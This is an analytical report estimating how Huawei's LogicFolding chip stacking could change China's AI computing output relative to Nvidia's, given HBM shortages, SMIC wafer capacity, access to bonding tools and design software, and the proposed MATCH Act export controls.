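LogicFolding would add to China's total computing power mainly by getting more computing from each gigabyte of HBM, the memory whose shortage now limits how many Ascends Huawei makes. It can't relieve that shortage, and it uses more silicon per transistor than a flat design. Even if folding doubled the computing power per gigabyte, the Ascends that Huawei could make with Chinese HBM in 2028 would provide only about 2% as much computing power as Nvidia's output that year, instead of about 1%.

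### How much silicon folding uses

Folding puts more transistors on each square millimetre of a chip's footprint, but it doesn't print more of them on each wafer. By Huawei's formula, the first folded Kirin has 238 million transistors per square millimetre, or 119 million in each of its two layers. The flat chip before it has 155 million. For the same number of transistors, SMIC therefore has to process about 30% more silicon:

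**155 / (238 / 2) ≈ 1.30**

This leaves out any bonding losses. It also assumes that both layers are full wafers, so the lower die uses as much silicon as the upper one. That is true of the Kirin, whose two dies are the same size.

The penalty may shrink as Huawei learns to fill both layers. Its 2030 target of 292 million transistors per square millimetre is 146 million per layer, which would take only 6% more silicon than a flat chip on today's N+3 process. But SMIC may have moved to N+4 by then. A flat N+4 chip could hold about 187 million by the same formula, so the folded chip would again need almost 30% more silicon than a flat one.

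Faster clocks make up for part of the loss in density. If an Ascend gained the same 12.7% in clock speed as the Kirin's performance core, a given area of silicon would do about 13% less work than in a flat chip (0.77 × 1.127 ≈ 0.87). Defects also increase the amount of silicon needed. With spare cores, a stack of two large dies would need about one and a half times as much silicon as two tested dies side by side. Combined with the lower density, that means about twice as much silicon per working transistor.

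LogicFolding looks more useful if only N+3 wafers are scarce. If the Kirin's lower die comes from the older N+2 process, as testers believe, each square millimetre of N+3 silicon now goes into a chip with 54% more transistors than before. How much China gains depends on what SMIC would otherwise have done with the N+2 wafers. Both processes rely on DUV machines, so SMIC could perhaps have used some of the N+2 equipment to make more N+3 wafers.

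Folding is therefore a poor way to get more computing from a wafer, but it can get more from a package because it fits more arithmetic units into the limited room. Huawei could also increase the computing per gigabyte of memory by putting more flat dies next to the same amount of memory, which would take less silicon than folding. Folding becomes the better choice once the package has no room for more dies, or once sending data between them takes too much time and energy.

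### Where this year's Ascends get their memory

Epoch AI estimates Huawei's production by adding up the memory Huawei can obtain. Its median estimate for 2026 is 1.5 million Ascend chips. It converts each chip into H100-equivalents by dividing the chip's peak speed by that of an Nvidia H100. An Ascend 950 counts as about 0.5 and the older 910C as about 0.76. The last column of the table multiplies Epoch AI's chip counts by these values.

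| Chip | Source of memory | Chips | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | slower memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 | 380,000 |
| Ascend 910C | foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled by 2025 | 430,000 | 330,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 | 120,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | HBM smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 | 40,000 |

Epoch AI's own total for Huawei is 880,000 H100-equivalents. It expects Nvidia to make 5.9 million chips worth 23 million H100-equivalents, about 26 times as much. Even at the extremes of Epoch AI's confidence intervals, Huawei would reach only 6% of Nvidia's output. The estimated number of Huawei chips has some outside support, because The Wall Street Journal reported that Huawei expected to ship 1.5 million. A week after Huawei brought forward its roadmap in September, *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) still put the gap at roughly 25-fold.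 The faster roadmap could hardly have changed this, since it moved chips due in 2027 and later.

Huawei will stop producing the 910C once the stockpiled HBM runs out. To keep the total computing power of its chips from falling, it would have to make about three 950s for every two 910Cs they replace, because the 910C is more powerful at the precision used for the comparison.

The estimate for the 950DT may be too high for 2026. Xu Zhijun, Huawei's rotating chairman, told reporters at the company's September conference that large-scale supply of the 950DT would begin at the end of 2026 or in early 2027. *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026) reported on 25 November that no Chinese company was yet making HBM in volume, and that Huawei was shipping HBM under its own name without saying who made it. If all the 950DTs slipped into 2027, Huawei's 2026 output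 would be about 720,000 H100-equivalents, or 3% of Nvidia's.

Huawei also plans to present an HBM design with twice the data-pin density of the HBM that Samsung and SK hynix now mass-produce, according to TechNode's *Huawei plans to unveil HBM design to challenge Samsung and SK hynix* (2026). More pins could let each stack deliver data faster, which would help a chip generate answers more quickly. But the number of stacks would still depend on how many wafers China's memory makers can process and how many of the stacks work.

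### From a memory shortage to a logic shortage

While memory limits production, a simple product gives Huawei's total:

**computing power produced = usable HBM × computing power per gigabyte**

Doubling each chip's computing power doesn't raise China's total if each chip also needs twice as much memory, because Huawei can then make only half as many chips from the same supply of HBM. Huawei plans to give its next-generation chip, the 960DT, twice the 8-bit speed of the 950DT, but also twice the memory (288 GB instead of up to 144 GB). The 960DT would therefore get no more computing out of China's HBM than the 144 GB version of the 950DT does.

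For its forecast to 2028, Epoch AI counts only chips with Chinese HBM. It starts from SemiAnalysis's estimates that CXMT will increase the wafers it devotes to HBM from 30,000 a month at the end of 2026 to 100,000 a month at the end of 2028. It assumes Huawei gets 75% of CXMT's HBM in 2026 and 65% in 2028, and adds a small contribution from XMC, another Chinese memory maker. It also allows five months from the start of a wafer to a finished chip. For Nvidia, it assumes a share of world HBM production of 52% in 2026 and 44% in 2028.

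| | 2026 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's advantage in usable HBM | 73-fold | 11-fold |
| Nvidia's advantage in computing power per gigabyte | 2.7-fold | 9-fold |
| Nvidia's total advantage | about 200-fold | about 100-fold |
| Huawei's output with Chinese HBM (H100-equivalents) | about 0.12 million | about 1 million |

The memory gap narrows quickly because CXMT is starting from almost nothing and its yields should improve. But Nvidia's chips get much more computing out of each gigabyte of memory, so Huawei's weak logic becomes a bigger part of the problem. By 2028, extra HBM alone would do less to close the computing gap than it would today, which is the strongest argument for folding as a way to increase China's supply.

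Huawei's choice of memory also contributes to the change. Epoch AI assumes that this year's 950DTs have only 96 GB each because CXMT can't yet make taller stacks in volume. That would give them more computing power per gigabyte than the 960DT will have. Nvidia may instead increase its computing power per gigabyte, since Epoch AI's median estimate is that Rubin Ultra will have only 256 GB. If Nvidia kept the full terabyte, it could make fewer chips from the same supply of HBM, and its advantage per gigabyte would be much smaller.

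These estimates are uncertain, but even at the extremes of Epoch AI's intervals, Nvidia makes more than 20 times as much computing power as Huawei could make with Chinese HBM. The gap is smaller in memory bandwidth, where Huawei's total rises from 1.4% of Nvidia's in 2026 to 3.2% in 2028.

Epoch AI gives only a rough scenario for 2030. It assumes that by the end of that year Chinese companies will be processing 2 million memory wafers a month, well above the 1.4 million in some published forecasts, and using 30% of them for HBM. Huawei could then make about 12–18 million H100-equivalents a year, or 12–18% of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make in 2028.

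The scenario depends heavily on how much memory goes with each chip. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei makes only the Ascend 980, with 384 GB of memory and 16 PFLOPS at 4-bit precision, which implies 8 PFLOPS at 8 bits. That is three times as much computing per gigabyte as the 960DT has. With the 960DT's ratio, the same HBM would support only 4–6 million H100-equivalents. Huawei's latest 8-bit figure for the 980 is 7.2 PFLOPS, which would lower Epoch AI's range to about 11–16 million if the chip did have 384 GB.

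### What doubling each chip's performance would do

The next table shows what would happen if folding doubled the performance of every Ascend while the total supply of HBM and the amount on each chip stayed the same. It is an illustration, not a forecast. Output is in millions of H100-equivalents a year, and each percentage is Huawei's output divided by Nvidia's.

| Case | Huawei, not folded | Nvidia | Huawei's output relative to Nvidia's | If each Ascend were twice as fast |
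|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2028, Chinese HBM only | 1 | 100 | 1% | 2% |
| 2030 scenario, Nvidia stays at its 2028 level | 12–18 | 100 | 12–18% | 24–36% |
| 2030 scenario, Nvidia doubles its output after 2028 | 12–18 | 200 | 6–9% | 12–18% |

In 2028 the doubling would add about 1 million H100-equivalents, more than Huawei's entire output this year. That would matter to Chinese labs, but it would hardly change the ratio to Nvidia. In the 2030 scenario it would add 12–18 million. Folding could therefore help China much more once it has plenty of memory, as long as SMIC could make the extra logic.

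The table's assumptions favor folding. The 2028 row is based on folding reaching Ascend about two years early. Even in 2030, the new chip would probably make up only part of Huawei's production. If folded chips used a quarter of the HBM, doubling their performance would raise the total by 25%, from 12–18 million to 15–23 million.

The first folded Kirin also achieved less than a doubling. If an Ascend could use all of the Kirin's 54% gain in density for arithmetic, and its clock ran 12.7% faster, its peak performance would rise by about 74%. If Nvidia's stacked chips gained as much, Huawei's share would return to its original level.

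Peak speed also overstates how much LogicFolding would help with generating answers, which depends more on memory bandwidth. Measured by bandwidth, Huawei's 2028 share would stay at 3.2% even if the logic doubled. Training and reading prompts would benefit more.

### Whether SMIC could make enough logic

SMIC seems to have enough advanced wafer capacity for today's Ascends. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) estimates its capacity for 7 nm and better processes at 45,000 wafers a month by the end of 2025, growing to 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. The report calls these figures conservative and concludes that HBM has replaced SMIC as the bottleneck. It estimates that Huawei could make more than 5 million 910Cs in 2026 if it had enough HBM for all the logic that SMIC could print.

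A rough calculation leads to the same conclusion. A standard 300 mm wafer has room for about 143 dies of 400 mm², and at Epoch AI's assumed defect rate about 50 of them would work, enough for 25 Ascend 950s. The table shows how many wafers SMIC would need to process each month to make the 1.07 million 950s in Epoch AI's estimate, and to make the same number of chips with a two-layer stack in place of each die. It uses the yields calculated earlier for 400 mm² dies and stacks, with and without spare cores.

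| Design | No spare cores | Spare cores |
|---|---|---|
| Two flat dies per chip | 3,500 | 1,700 |
| Two folded stacks per chip | 20,000 | 5,200 |

With spare cores, SMIC could make a million folded Ascends a year with less than a tenth of its 2026 capacity. Without them, it would need a third of that capacity. SMIC could therefore supply the extra silicon as long as memory keeps the number of chips this low. But each folded chip would have only 54% more transistors if Ascend lost as much density per layer as the Kirin did.

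This changes if China's HBM grows as fast as in the 2030 scenario. Huawei would then be making roughly 3–4.5 million Ascend 980s a year. If most of the 980's extra performance came from more silicon, each would need about 12 dies the size of the 950's. With spare cores, SMIC would need to process about 28,000–42,000 wafers a month for flat versions of these chips, and about 87,000–131,000 if Huawei replaced every die with a two-layer stack. The higher range exceeds the total capacity that Patel and colleagues expected for 2027. Better arithmetic units and faster clocks could cut these numbers substantially, but wafer supply could well limit how much China gains from folding once memory no longer does. Epoch AI also warns that using more logic per gigabyte of memory could move the bottleneck to SMIC.

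Phone chips compete with AI chips for the same wafers. At the same defect rate, ten million folded Kirins a year would take about 6,000 wafers a month, counting both layers. That is more than this year's flat Ascend 950s need. Patel and colleagues argued that China has little strategic reason to make phone chips at SMIC, because Chinese phone companies such as Xiaomi can still buy theirs from TSMC. But LogicFolding gives Huawei a reason to keep making phone chips, because it is learning to fold on Kirin before it tries to fold an Ascend.

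Other factories could ease the demand on SMIC. Patel and colleagues believe Huawei owns and runs some other plants, and they cited reports that these might together produce more than SMIC in 2026. Hua Hong will also be able to use SMIC's N+2 and N+3 processes under licence. STEEL Team and colleagues think Cambricon and Alibaba's chip business, T-Head, could benefit from this spread of knowledge, so some of the new capacity may go to Huawei's competitors.

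### China's other sources of computing power

Cambricon, Alibaba, Baidu and Biren also need HBM for their AI chips, so Epoch AI expects Huawei's share of CXMT's output to fall. On its assumptions, Huawei would get about two-thirds of all Chinese HBM in 2028. If the other companies got as much computing from each gigabyte as Huawei, China's total from domestic HBM would be about 1.5 million H100-equivalents. If LogicFolding doubled the performance of Huawei's Ascend chips, that total would rise by only two-thirds, to about 2.5 million, because the other companies don't have LogicFolding.

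Smuggled HBM could add more, but nobody knows how much enters China. Epoch AI estimated the amount from unusual jumps in revenue at two distributors of Samsung chips that analysts suspect of selling restricted HBM to Chinese buyers. It assumed the excess revenue came from smuggled HBM sold at $15 per gigabyte, and calls the estimate highly speculative. In an extreme case Epoch AI considered, Huawei smuggles ten times as much HBM in 2028 as it gets from Chinese makers, and still reaches only 11% of Nvidia's output. That much HBM would cost more than $40 billion, which Epoch AI considers implausible. Folding would make smuggling more rewarding, since each smuggled stack would support more computing.

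In September 2025, Patel and colleagues correctly predicted that Huawei would be short of HBM once its stockpile ran out, but they underestimated how many chips it could make anyway. They expected fewer than a million Ascends in 2026 unless Huawei got more foreign HBM. They also expected CXMT to make about 2 million stacks, enough for 250,000–300,000 of the 910C. Epoch AI's estimate of 240,000 chips with Chinese HBM is close to that, but its estimate of the total is much higher, mainly because it includes 750,000 of the 950PR. Patel and colleagues had considered slower memory unsuitable for large-scale inference, but Huawei designed the 950PR for the stage of inference that depends least on memory.

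Imports could matter more than LogicFolding for the rest of this decade. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, estimated that exporting 3 million H200s to China in 2026 would give it more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. If each H200 counts as one H100-equivalent, those exports would provide three times as much computing power as the chips Huawei could make with Chinese HBM in 2028. Licences have covered far fewer chips, and most of the H200s have not reached the mainland.

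According to the same analysis, even a hundredfold increase in Huawei's production by 2027 would leave it below half of Nvidia's. This is hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's numbers. A hundred times Huawei's total 2026 output would be 88 million H100-equivalents, nearly as much as Nvidia should make in 2028. The claim holds only if the starting point is much lower, such as the 0.12 million H100-equivalents that Huawei could make this year with Chinese HBM.

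Official figures measure the computing power already installed in China, including imported chips. Tao (2025), in *China's AI compute centers*, reported 788 EFLOPS at 16-bit precision in June 2025, equivalent to about 800,000 H100s. The research firm IDC expected 1,037 EFLOPS by the end of 2025 and 2,782 EFLOPS (about 2.8 million H100s) by 2028. IDC's forecast now looks low, because it implies that China would add about 1.8 million H100-equivalents from 2026 to 2028, and Huawei alone may make half of that in 2026.

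Tao also cited Epoch AI estimates that the United States had about 70% of the world's AI computing power and China about 15%. This roughly fivefold gap in installed computing power is much smaller than the 25-fold gap between Nvidia's and Huawei's production. Chinese companies bought many foreign chips before the controls tightened, and those chips still work. As they age, China will depend more on what it can make or import each year.

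At the September conference, Huawei's Xu Zhijun said he thought supply would not catch up with demand until about 2029 worldwide, and possibly later in China. He also said Huawei's own data showed that Ascend had overtaken Nvidia in the Chinese market, though he admitted that Nvidia's share was hard to measure. Shilov (2026) reported in *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* that the shortage had led Huawei to put off selling Ascends widely abroad.

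### Huawei's Horinger site and the largest American one

Huawei's campus at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, illustrates the shortage. It is probably one of the largest AI sites in China, but Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, estimate that it has the computing power of 81,000 H100s, about 7% as much as Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee. They found only two other Chinese sites likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger.

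Cottier and Bye used satellite images to count the cooling units on each building, estimated how much heat these could remove, and inferred how much computing equipment the building could hold. Moving fans and water vapour above the cooling towers showed which buildings were running. From Huawei's chip sales, allowing four months for installation, they estimated that the site held about 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 of the older 910Bs. Those 910Cs would be roughly 11% of all that were sold by March 2026. The 90% confidence interval for the site's computing power is 36,000 to 141,000 H100-equivalents, and even the upper end is about an eighth of Colossus 2's computing power.

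Colossus 2 is 14 times the size of Horinger, with roughly 1.1 million H100-equivalents. This one American site has more computing power than all the Ascends Huawei is likely to make in 2026.

Horinger will grow slowly. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) projects 104,000 H100-equivalents by the end of December and 141,000 in early 2028, when a building for the Ascend 950 should open. If its chips performed twice as well, Horinger would now have 14% of Colossus 2's computing power.

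### What one large training run needs

A lab can train a frontier model with only part of a country's supply, as long as it has enough chips in one place, on a good network, for a few months. Huawei is setting up and testing a cluster of 256,000 Ascend chips to train such models. Liao Heng, its chief semiconductor scientist, told reporters that about 200,000 chips was a fairly conservative size given how much power a single campus can receive. He expects six or seven Chinese labs to train models with 10–40 trillion parameters over the next two years, compared with about 5 trillion today.

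A cluster of 256,000 chips would use about a sixth of Huawei's estimated 2026 production. But if the chips were all 950DTs, the version for training, the cluster would use 80% of this year's supply of 320,000. If seven labs each wanted 200,000 950DTs, they would need 1.4 million, more than four times that supply. China can therefore equip one or two labs for very large training runs well before it can equip all seven.

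The 256,000-chip cluster would equal about 129,000 H100s, more than Horinger has now. A run that took 100 days on it would take about 11 days on Colossus 2, if one job could use all of Colossus 2 and both clusters reached the same utilisation. A Chinese lab could still finish the run, but it would have less computing power left for experiments beforehand and for serving the model afterwards.

Other Chinese companies are building large clusters. China Daily's *Supernodes emerging as new standard for computing power* (2026) described the Dawning 8000, made by the computer company Sugon, as China's first domestically produced cluster of 100,000 AI chips. The food delivery company Meituan says it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese AI chips. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examined whether that claim is plausible. If Meituan's account is right,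 50,000 Chinese chips are enough to train a very large model, though not necessarily one that matches the best American models.

Folding could help a single training run sooner than it helps the national total. If a campus has only enough power for about 200,000 chips, and folding doubles each chip's performance at the same power, the largest run the campus can host also doubles. Huawei could reserve its first folded Ascends for training and use flat chips for inference, even if yields were poor. If only 12% of the stacks worked, SMIC would need about 45,000 wafers to make 200,000 folded chips with two stacks each, or roughly three weeks of the advanced capacity that Patel and colleagues forecast for 2026.

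## Access to bonding tools and design software under export controls

China can buy or make most of the machines it needs to bond two layers of logic, and today's export controls do little to stop it. The controlled machines matter more for adding a third layer, which Huawei may need to reach its 2031 density target. Design software is a separate obstacle, because folded circuits need tools with functions that flat chips don't require. In early December 2026, a US bill that would tighten controls on chipmaking equipment was about to become part of the annual defence bill. The version that a House committee considered in April could cover many bonding machines, although it doesn't name them.

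### The machines, step by step

To make a folded chip, a manufacturer first etches deep holes into one of two wafers and fills them with copper. These vertical wires, called through-silicon vias, carry power and signals in from the package. The manufacturer then polishes both wafers very flat, aligns them and presses them together. It grinds one wafer down from the back until the ends of the vias show, checks the bonds and cuts the stack into chips. The table lists the main suppliers and Epoch AI's view of which machines are under export control.

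| Step | Main suppliers | Controlled? |
|---|---|---|
| Etching the vias | Lam Research (US), Tokyo Electron (Japan) | Lam yes, Tokyo Electron no |
| Lining and filling the vias | Applied Materials and Lam (US), Tokyo Electron | yes |
| Thinning wafers | DISCO and Tokyo Seimitsu (Japan) | limited restrictions |
| Mounting thin wafers on carriers, and alignment | SUSS MicroTec (Germany), EV Group (Austria), others | no |
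| Bonding wafer to wafer | EV Group | no |
| Bonding single dies to a wafer | Besi (Netherlands), Applied Materials | no |
| Measuring alignment and finding faults | KLA and Onto Innovation (US), Camtek (Israel) | no |
| Cutting wafers into dies | DISCO, Panasonic, others | no |

Epoch AI also says that the export controls don't cover the polishing machines. It concludes that the controls don't prevent Huawei from stacking two layers, but that raising yields or adding a third layer would be harder.

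The third layer is harder because only two dies can lie face to face. The Kirin's two dies do, so signals between them cross through copper pads. Only power and outside connections need vias through the silicon, and about 80,000 are enough. A third die would have to sit against the back of one of the others, and every signal to it would need a via. If Huawei folded circuits onto that layer as finely as it does now, it would need more than 5 million vias, over 60 times as many. At their present size, the vias and the clearance around them would take up about five times the usable area of the die. To keep them to 8% of the area, as in the Kirin, Huawei would have to make each via about an eighth as wide. Etching and filling such narrow holes requires better machines, and the export controls cover many of them.

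Epoch AI's point about yield fits its own table less well, since the table lists the machines that find bad bonds as uncontrolled.

The controls on vias also have a weakness, since Huawei's partners already make vias for the Kirin and, according to ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*, Chinese etching and deposition machines are at or near the level that advanced chips require. China might struggle to build enough of these machines, and they may be slower. But the controls on stacking are tightest where China has fairly good machines of its own, while wafer bonding, for which Epoch AI lists only one foreign supplier, is not controlled.

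### Which bonding machines China can buy

B.W. Yang told techsoda that the United States, the Netherlands and Japan strictly control the machines that bond single dies to a wafer, but Epoch AI lists them as uncontrolled. Both say China can get EV Group's wafer-to-wafer machines, the type LogicFolding uses, so the disagreement hardly affects the Kirin. It could matter a good deal for Ascend, because die-to-wafer bonding lets a manufacturer discard bad dies before stacking them.

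Neither Yang nor Epoch AI names the regulation behind the claim, and they may have different buyers in mind. Governments restrict some machines for a whole country and others only for certain customers. Rhodium Group's *Slaying Self-Reliance* explains that US rules from December 2024 apply a wider list of equipment to sixteen organisations, including factories and research centres linked to Huawei, SMIC subsidiaries and the memory maker XMC. A Chinese packaging company outside this group might therefore be able to buy a machine that the sixteen cannot.

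Access also depends on the seller's nationality. According to ChinaTalk, American toolmakers are not allowed to service equipment in China's advanced factories, while ASML and Tokyo Electron still do. SMIC would therefore probably find it much harder to get and maintain a bonder from Applied Materials than one from Besi. The "no" in Epoch AI's table probably means only that there is no general ban. Besi might still be barred from shipping a hybrid bonder to a plant that works for Huawei.

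Besi's accounts give only a rough clue. The company kept reporting weak demand in China until the end of 2024. China's share of its sales then rose from about 27% in the first half of 2025 to 45% in the fourth quarter, when total orders reached a record €250 million. In the first quarter of 2026, customers ordered more than twice as many hybrid bonders as a year earlier.

Besi's sales to China may have been mostly of machines other than hybrid bonders. The company makes many kinds of assembly equipment, and Zhang, Wong and colleagues (2026) report in *ASML Is Building a Hybrid Bonding Tool* that its hybrid-bonding business is mostly in logic and concentrated at TSMC and Intel. EV Group's sales would be better evidence, but the company is private and doesn't publish them. Epoch AI thinks EV Group's sales to China have probably grown.

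American influence over Besi may increase. On 26 October Applied Materials agreed to raise its stake in Besi from 9% to about 20%, pending a US antitrust review, according to 권 (2026), in *어플라이드, 베시 지분 20%로…AI칩 '하이브리드 본딩' 경쟁 가열* (roughly, "Applied to hold 20% of Besi as competition in hybrid bonding heats up"). The two companies already offer a joint system, Kinex, that cleans, aligns, bonds and inspects dies in one machine. The US can restrict a system built partly from American modules more easily than a purely Dutch one, though a minority stake wouldn't by itself let Washington decide where Besi sells.

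### Chinese substitutes

Naura, one of China's largest makers of chip equipment, presented a hybrid bonder in March 2026. Yang says that Naura and another Chinese company, Piotech, supply machines that can bond at a pitch of 1.5 micrometres, which is what the current Kirin needs. Epoch AI describes Hwatsing as China's leading supplier of polishing equipment.

Other reports suggest that the Chinese machines are at an earlier stage. AsiaAI.FYI's *China's Advanced Packaging Push* (2026), a summary of Korean reporting, said in September that much of the new packaging equipment was still in early validation, and that the next 6 to 12 months should show whether Chinese factories would accept Naura's bonders. Hsiao's *Chinese chip toolmakers buy into hybrid bonding* (2026) reported in October that China's largest toolmakers were also buying their way into the field.

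These accounts can both be true, because a machine may reach the right pitch in a demonstration long before a chipmaker risks expensive wafers on it. The chipmaker also needs to know how many wafers the machine bonds per hour, how often it misaligns them, how many dust particles it leaves behind and how often it breaks down. None of these sources gives such figures for the Chinese machines. Neither Yang nor Epoch AI identifies whose machines bond the Kirin, so the phone's success doesn't prove that the Chinese ones work.

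A bonder limited to 1.5 micrometres would also be out of date for Huawei's best phones by next autumn, because test silicon for the 2027 Kirin already has closer bonds. Zhang and colleagues add that die-to-wafer machines are harder to build than wafer-to-wafer ones, so Chinese companies will probably take longer to replace the die-to-wafer type, which would help most with large AI chips.

China has people who know the bonding process. Its packaging companies JCET, Tongfu and Huatian have decades of experience, and the memory maker YMTC already uses hybrid bonding in its flash memory. Flash chips run fairly cool and can tolerate defects, so YMTC's experience is more useful for bonding than for stacking logic chips, which run hotter.

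### Why design software is a separate obstacle

Engineers can't lay out billions of transistors by hand. They describe what a circuit should do, and electronic design automation (EDA) software turns the description into standard cells, places and connects them, and checks the result. The American companies Synopsys and Cadence dominate this business.

On a flat chip, design software chooses two coordinates for each cell. On a folded chip, it must also choose a layer. With two layers and n cells, there are 2ⁿ ways to divide the cells, too many to try one by one, so the software needs good shortcuts. The choices also affect one another, since moving a cell to the other layer may shorten one wire but lengthen three others, use up a bond that another path needed, or put two hot circuits on top of each other.

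A simpler method is to divide the circuit into layers first and then lay out each layer with ordinary software for flat chips. This works well when the division is obvious, as with a cache under a processor core, but less well when the best cut runs through the middle of the logic, because software that lays out one layer at a time can't correct a bad division.

Checking the timing becomes harder too, because a folded chip must work with every combination of fast and slow wafers. If engineers test slow, typical and fast versions of each wafer, the number of combinations is:

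**combinations = 3ᵏ, for k layers**

That gives 3 combinations for a flat chip, 9 for two layers and 27 for three, and engineers have to repeat each test at several voltages and temperatures. Combining fast and slow wafers can cause timing errors. If data comes from a fast wafer and the receiving register is on a slow one, the clock signal reaches the register late, and the register may take in the new value one tick too early. A slower clock doesn't fix this, because both signals start from the same tick. Designers have to add delay to the data path or adjust the clock on one layer.

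The Kirin shows that Huawei has software good enough to design a phone chip with folded logic. It is weaker evidence that the software can place individual cells freely across two layers, because Huawei folded only selected paths. The teardowns also showed mostly logic above memory, which engineers could largely plan by hand.

The day after Huawei's announcement in May, researchers at Peking University presented a prototype tool that takes a "true-3D" approach, working on all the layers together, and is reportedly compatible with LogicFolding. Empyrean, one of China's main EDA companies, then released Argus, which Cao describes as a platform for the physical verification of three-dimensional chips. Such software checks, for example, that a finished layout obeys the factory's rules and that its connections match the intended circuit. Peking University's tool is closer to what LogicFolding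 needs most, but before a company can risk an expensive chip on it, the tool has to handle very large designs and produce results that match the factory's measurements.

Cao reported that analysts have doubts about Chinese design software, and evidence from flat chips gives those doubts some support. STEEL Team and colleagues found only one set of standard cells in the Kirin 9030, whereas TSMC's comparable N6 process has a dense set and a fast one, so designers can save the fast cells for the slowest paths. STEEL Team and colleagues think SMIC's narrower range of cells probably reflects its smaller customer base and China's limited design software. LogicFolding also speeds up the slowest paths, so part of its benefit to Huawei may come from making up for cells that TSMC's customers already have.

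### The bill before Congress

Governments don't appear to have introduced any controls aimed specifically at LogicFolding. The main proposal that could affect it is the MATCH Act, which members of both parties introduced in April, before Huawei's announcement. Senate Democrats' *Leader Schumer And Senators Kim, Ricketts, Risch Introduce MATCH Act* says the bill aims to deny adversaries "chokepoint" equipment that they can't build themselves. The bill would press allies to match US controls and, if they didn't, would extend US rules to their companies.

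The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026), the version before the Foreign Affairs Committee in April, could apply to bonding machines in two ways.

One way to restrict bonding tools is through the list of chokepoint equipment. Selling anything on the list to Chinese-owned factories would require a licence, which governments would normally refuse. The list would have to include many machines that are already controlled, and US agencies could add others that no Chinese company makes in high volume and at a level comparable to the world leader's. EV Group's bonders might well qualify today, but they would stop qualifying if Naura or Piotech caught up. Their eligibility therefore depends on the same factory trials that will determine whether China still needs the foreign machines.

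The text's suggested examples for review include light sources, lasers and electrostatic chucks, which hold wafers in place, but not bonders. A June amendment has the same examples (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026).

Bonding tools could also be restricted according to who buys them. The April text would stop shipments of nearly any equipment with American content or technology to Chinese toolmakers and to Chinese factories that make advanced chips, so a bonder for SMIC could be covered without being on any list. The text would also require a licence for servicing, including repairs, calibration, training and software updates. But Austria, where EV Group is based, would be affected only if it counted as an "allied supplier country", which the text defines as one that makes chokepoint equipment. And if a separate packaging company bonded SMIC's wafers, regulators would have to decide whether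 its plant was producing advanced chips.

The bill would do little to limit Huawei's access to design software, because it restricts manufacturing equipment and factories, not the offices where Huawei designs its chips.

In July the MATCH Act and two bills on AI chips moved into the annual defence bill, and Beijing objected (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). In August three conservative groups urged House leaders to keep the measures in it, although Semafor noted that the White House was opposed. Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed the measures on 3 December (Political Wire, 2026, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*). *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reported the next day that his was the last approval they needed to go into the defence bill. The bill's text was due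 within days, and Congress still had to pass it.

The Dutch government is trying to get the MATCH Act dropped, and its trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, is seeking support from other EU countries. Sjoerdsma told parliament on 26 November, "The Netherlands will not have its policies dictated to it," as quoted in Xinhua's *The Netherlands strongly opposes U.S. semiconductor export control bill* (2026). The government is mainly concerned about ASML's lithography business, but Besi is also Dutch, and China accounted for almost half its sales in late 2025.

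### Whether controls on bonding would work

The case for controlling exports of bonders is that few companies make them and the Chinese versions are unproven, so governments can still restrict China's access. Hybrid bonding is also one of the few ways left for China to improve its chips without better lithography. A control could affect memory as well as logic, because manufacturers expect to need hybrid bonding for HBM stacks of 16 or 20 layers and more. Since HBM is China's worst shortage, the effect on memory may be a stronger reason for controls than LogicFolding.

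An export ban would guarantee customers for Naura and Piotech, whose machines Chinese factories might otherwise avoid. TrendForce reported in the spring that Hua Hong might be able to replace restricted American equipment with machines from other foreign or Chinese suppliers. Export controls also can't block the knowledge that Chinese companies already have. Wilcox points out that Tongfu can use its permanent AMD licence for any customer, although a licence from 2016 probably doesn't cover the fine bonding that LogicFolding needs.

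The benefit to the United States would also be small at first, since Huawei doesn't plan a folded Ascend until about 2030. A ban would therefore cost European toolmakers sales now for an uncertain effect in the 2030s.

Restricting service could have a faster effect, but experts disagree about how much. ChinaTalk reports that some expect China's imported machines to stop working within a year without foreign help. It also notes that many of the engineers who maintain these machines are Chinese, so the factories could hire them and would then mainly need spare parts. Lithography machines would be the hardest to keep running, since China has no equivalent of ASML's. Losing service for them would hurt LogicFolding more than a ban on bonders, because SMIC has to print every layer.

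Forcing allies to comply has failed before. In 1982 the Reagan administration ordered American companies and their European subsidiaries to stop work on a Soviet gas pipeline. European governments told the companies to carry on, and the administration withdrew the order a few months later. ChinaTalk calls the comparison imperfect, because the US has been negotiating over chip equipment for years and the Dutch and Japanese already accept some American jurisdiction over it.

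Any delay gives China time to stockpile, as it did with HBM in 2024. The April text gives allies 240 days to adopt matching controls, with a possible 60-day extension, while Xinhua and ChinaTalk describe a 150-day limit. If the bill became law at the end of December 2026, the deadline would fall between late May and late October 2027. Huawei would have to commit to its first folded Ascend design around then, so it could order bonders before the rules took effect without knowing whether it could get them serviced.
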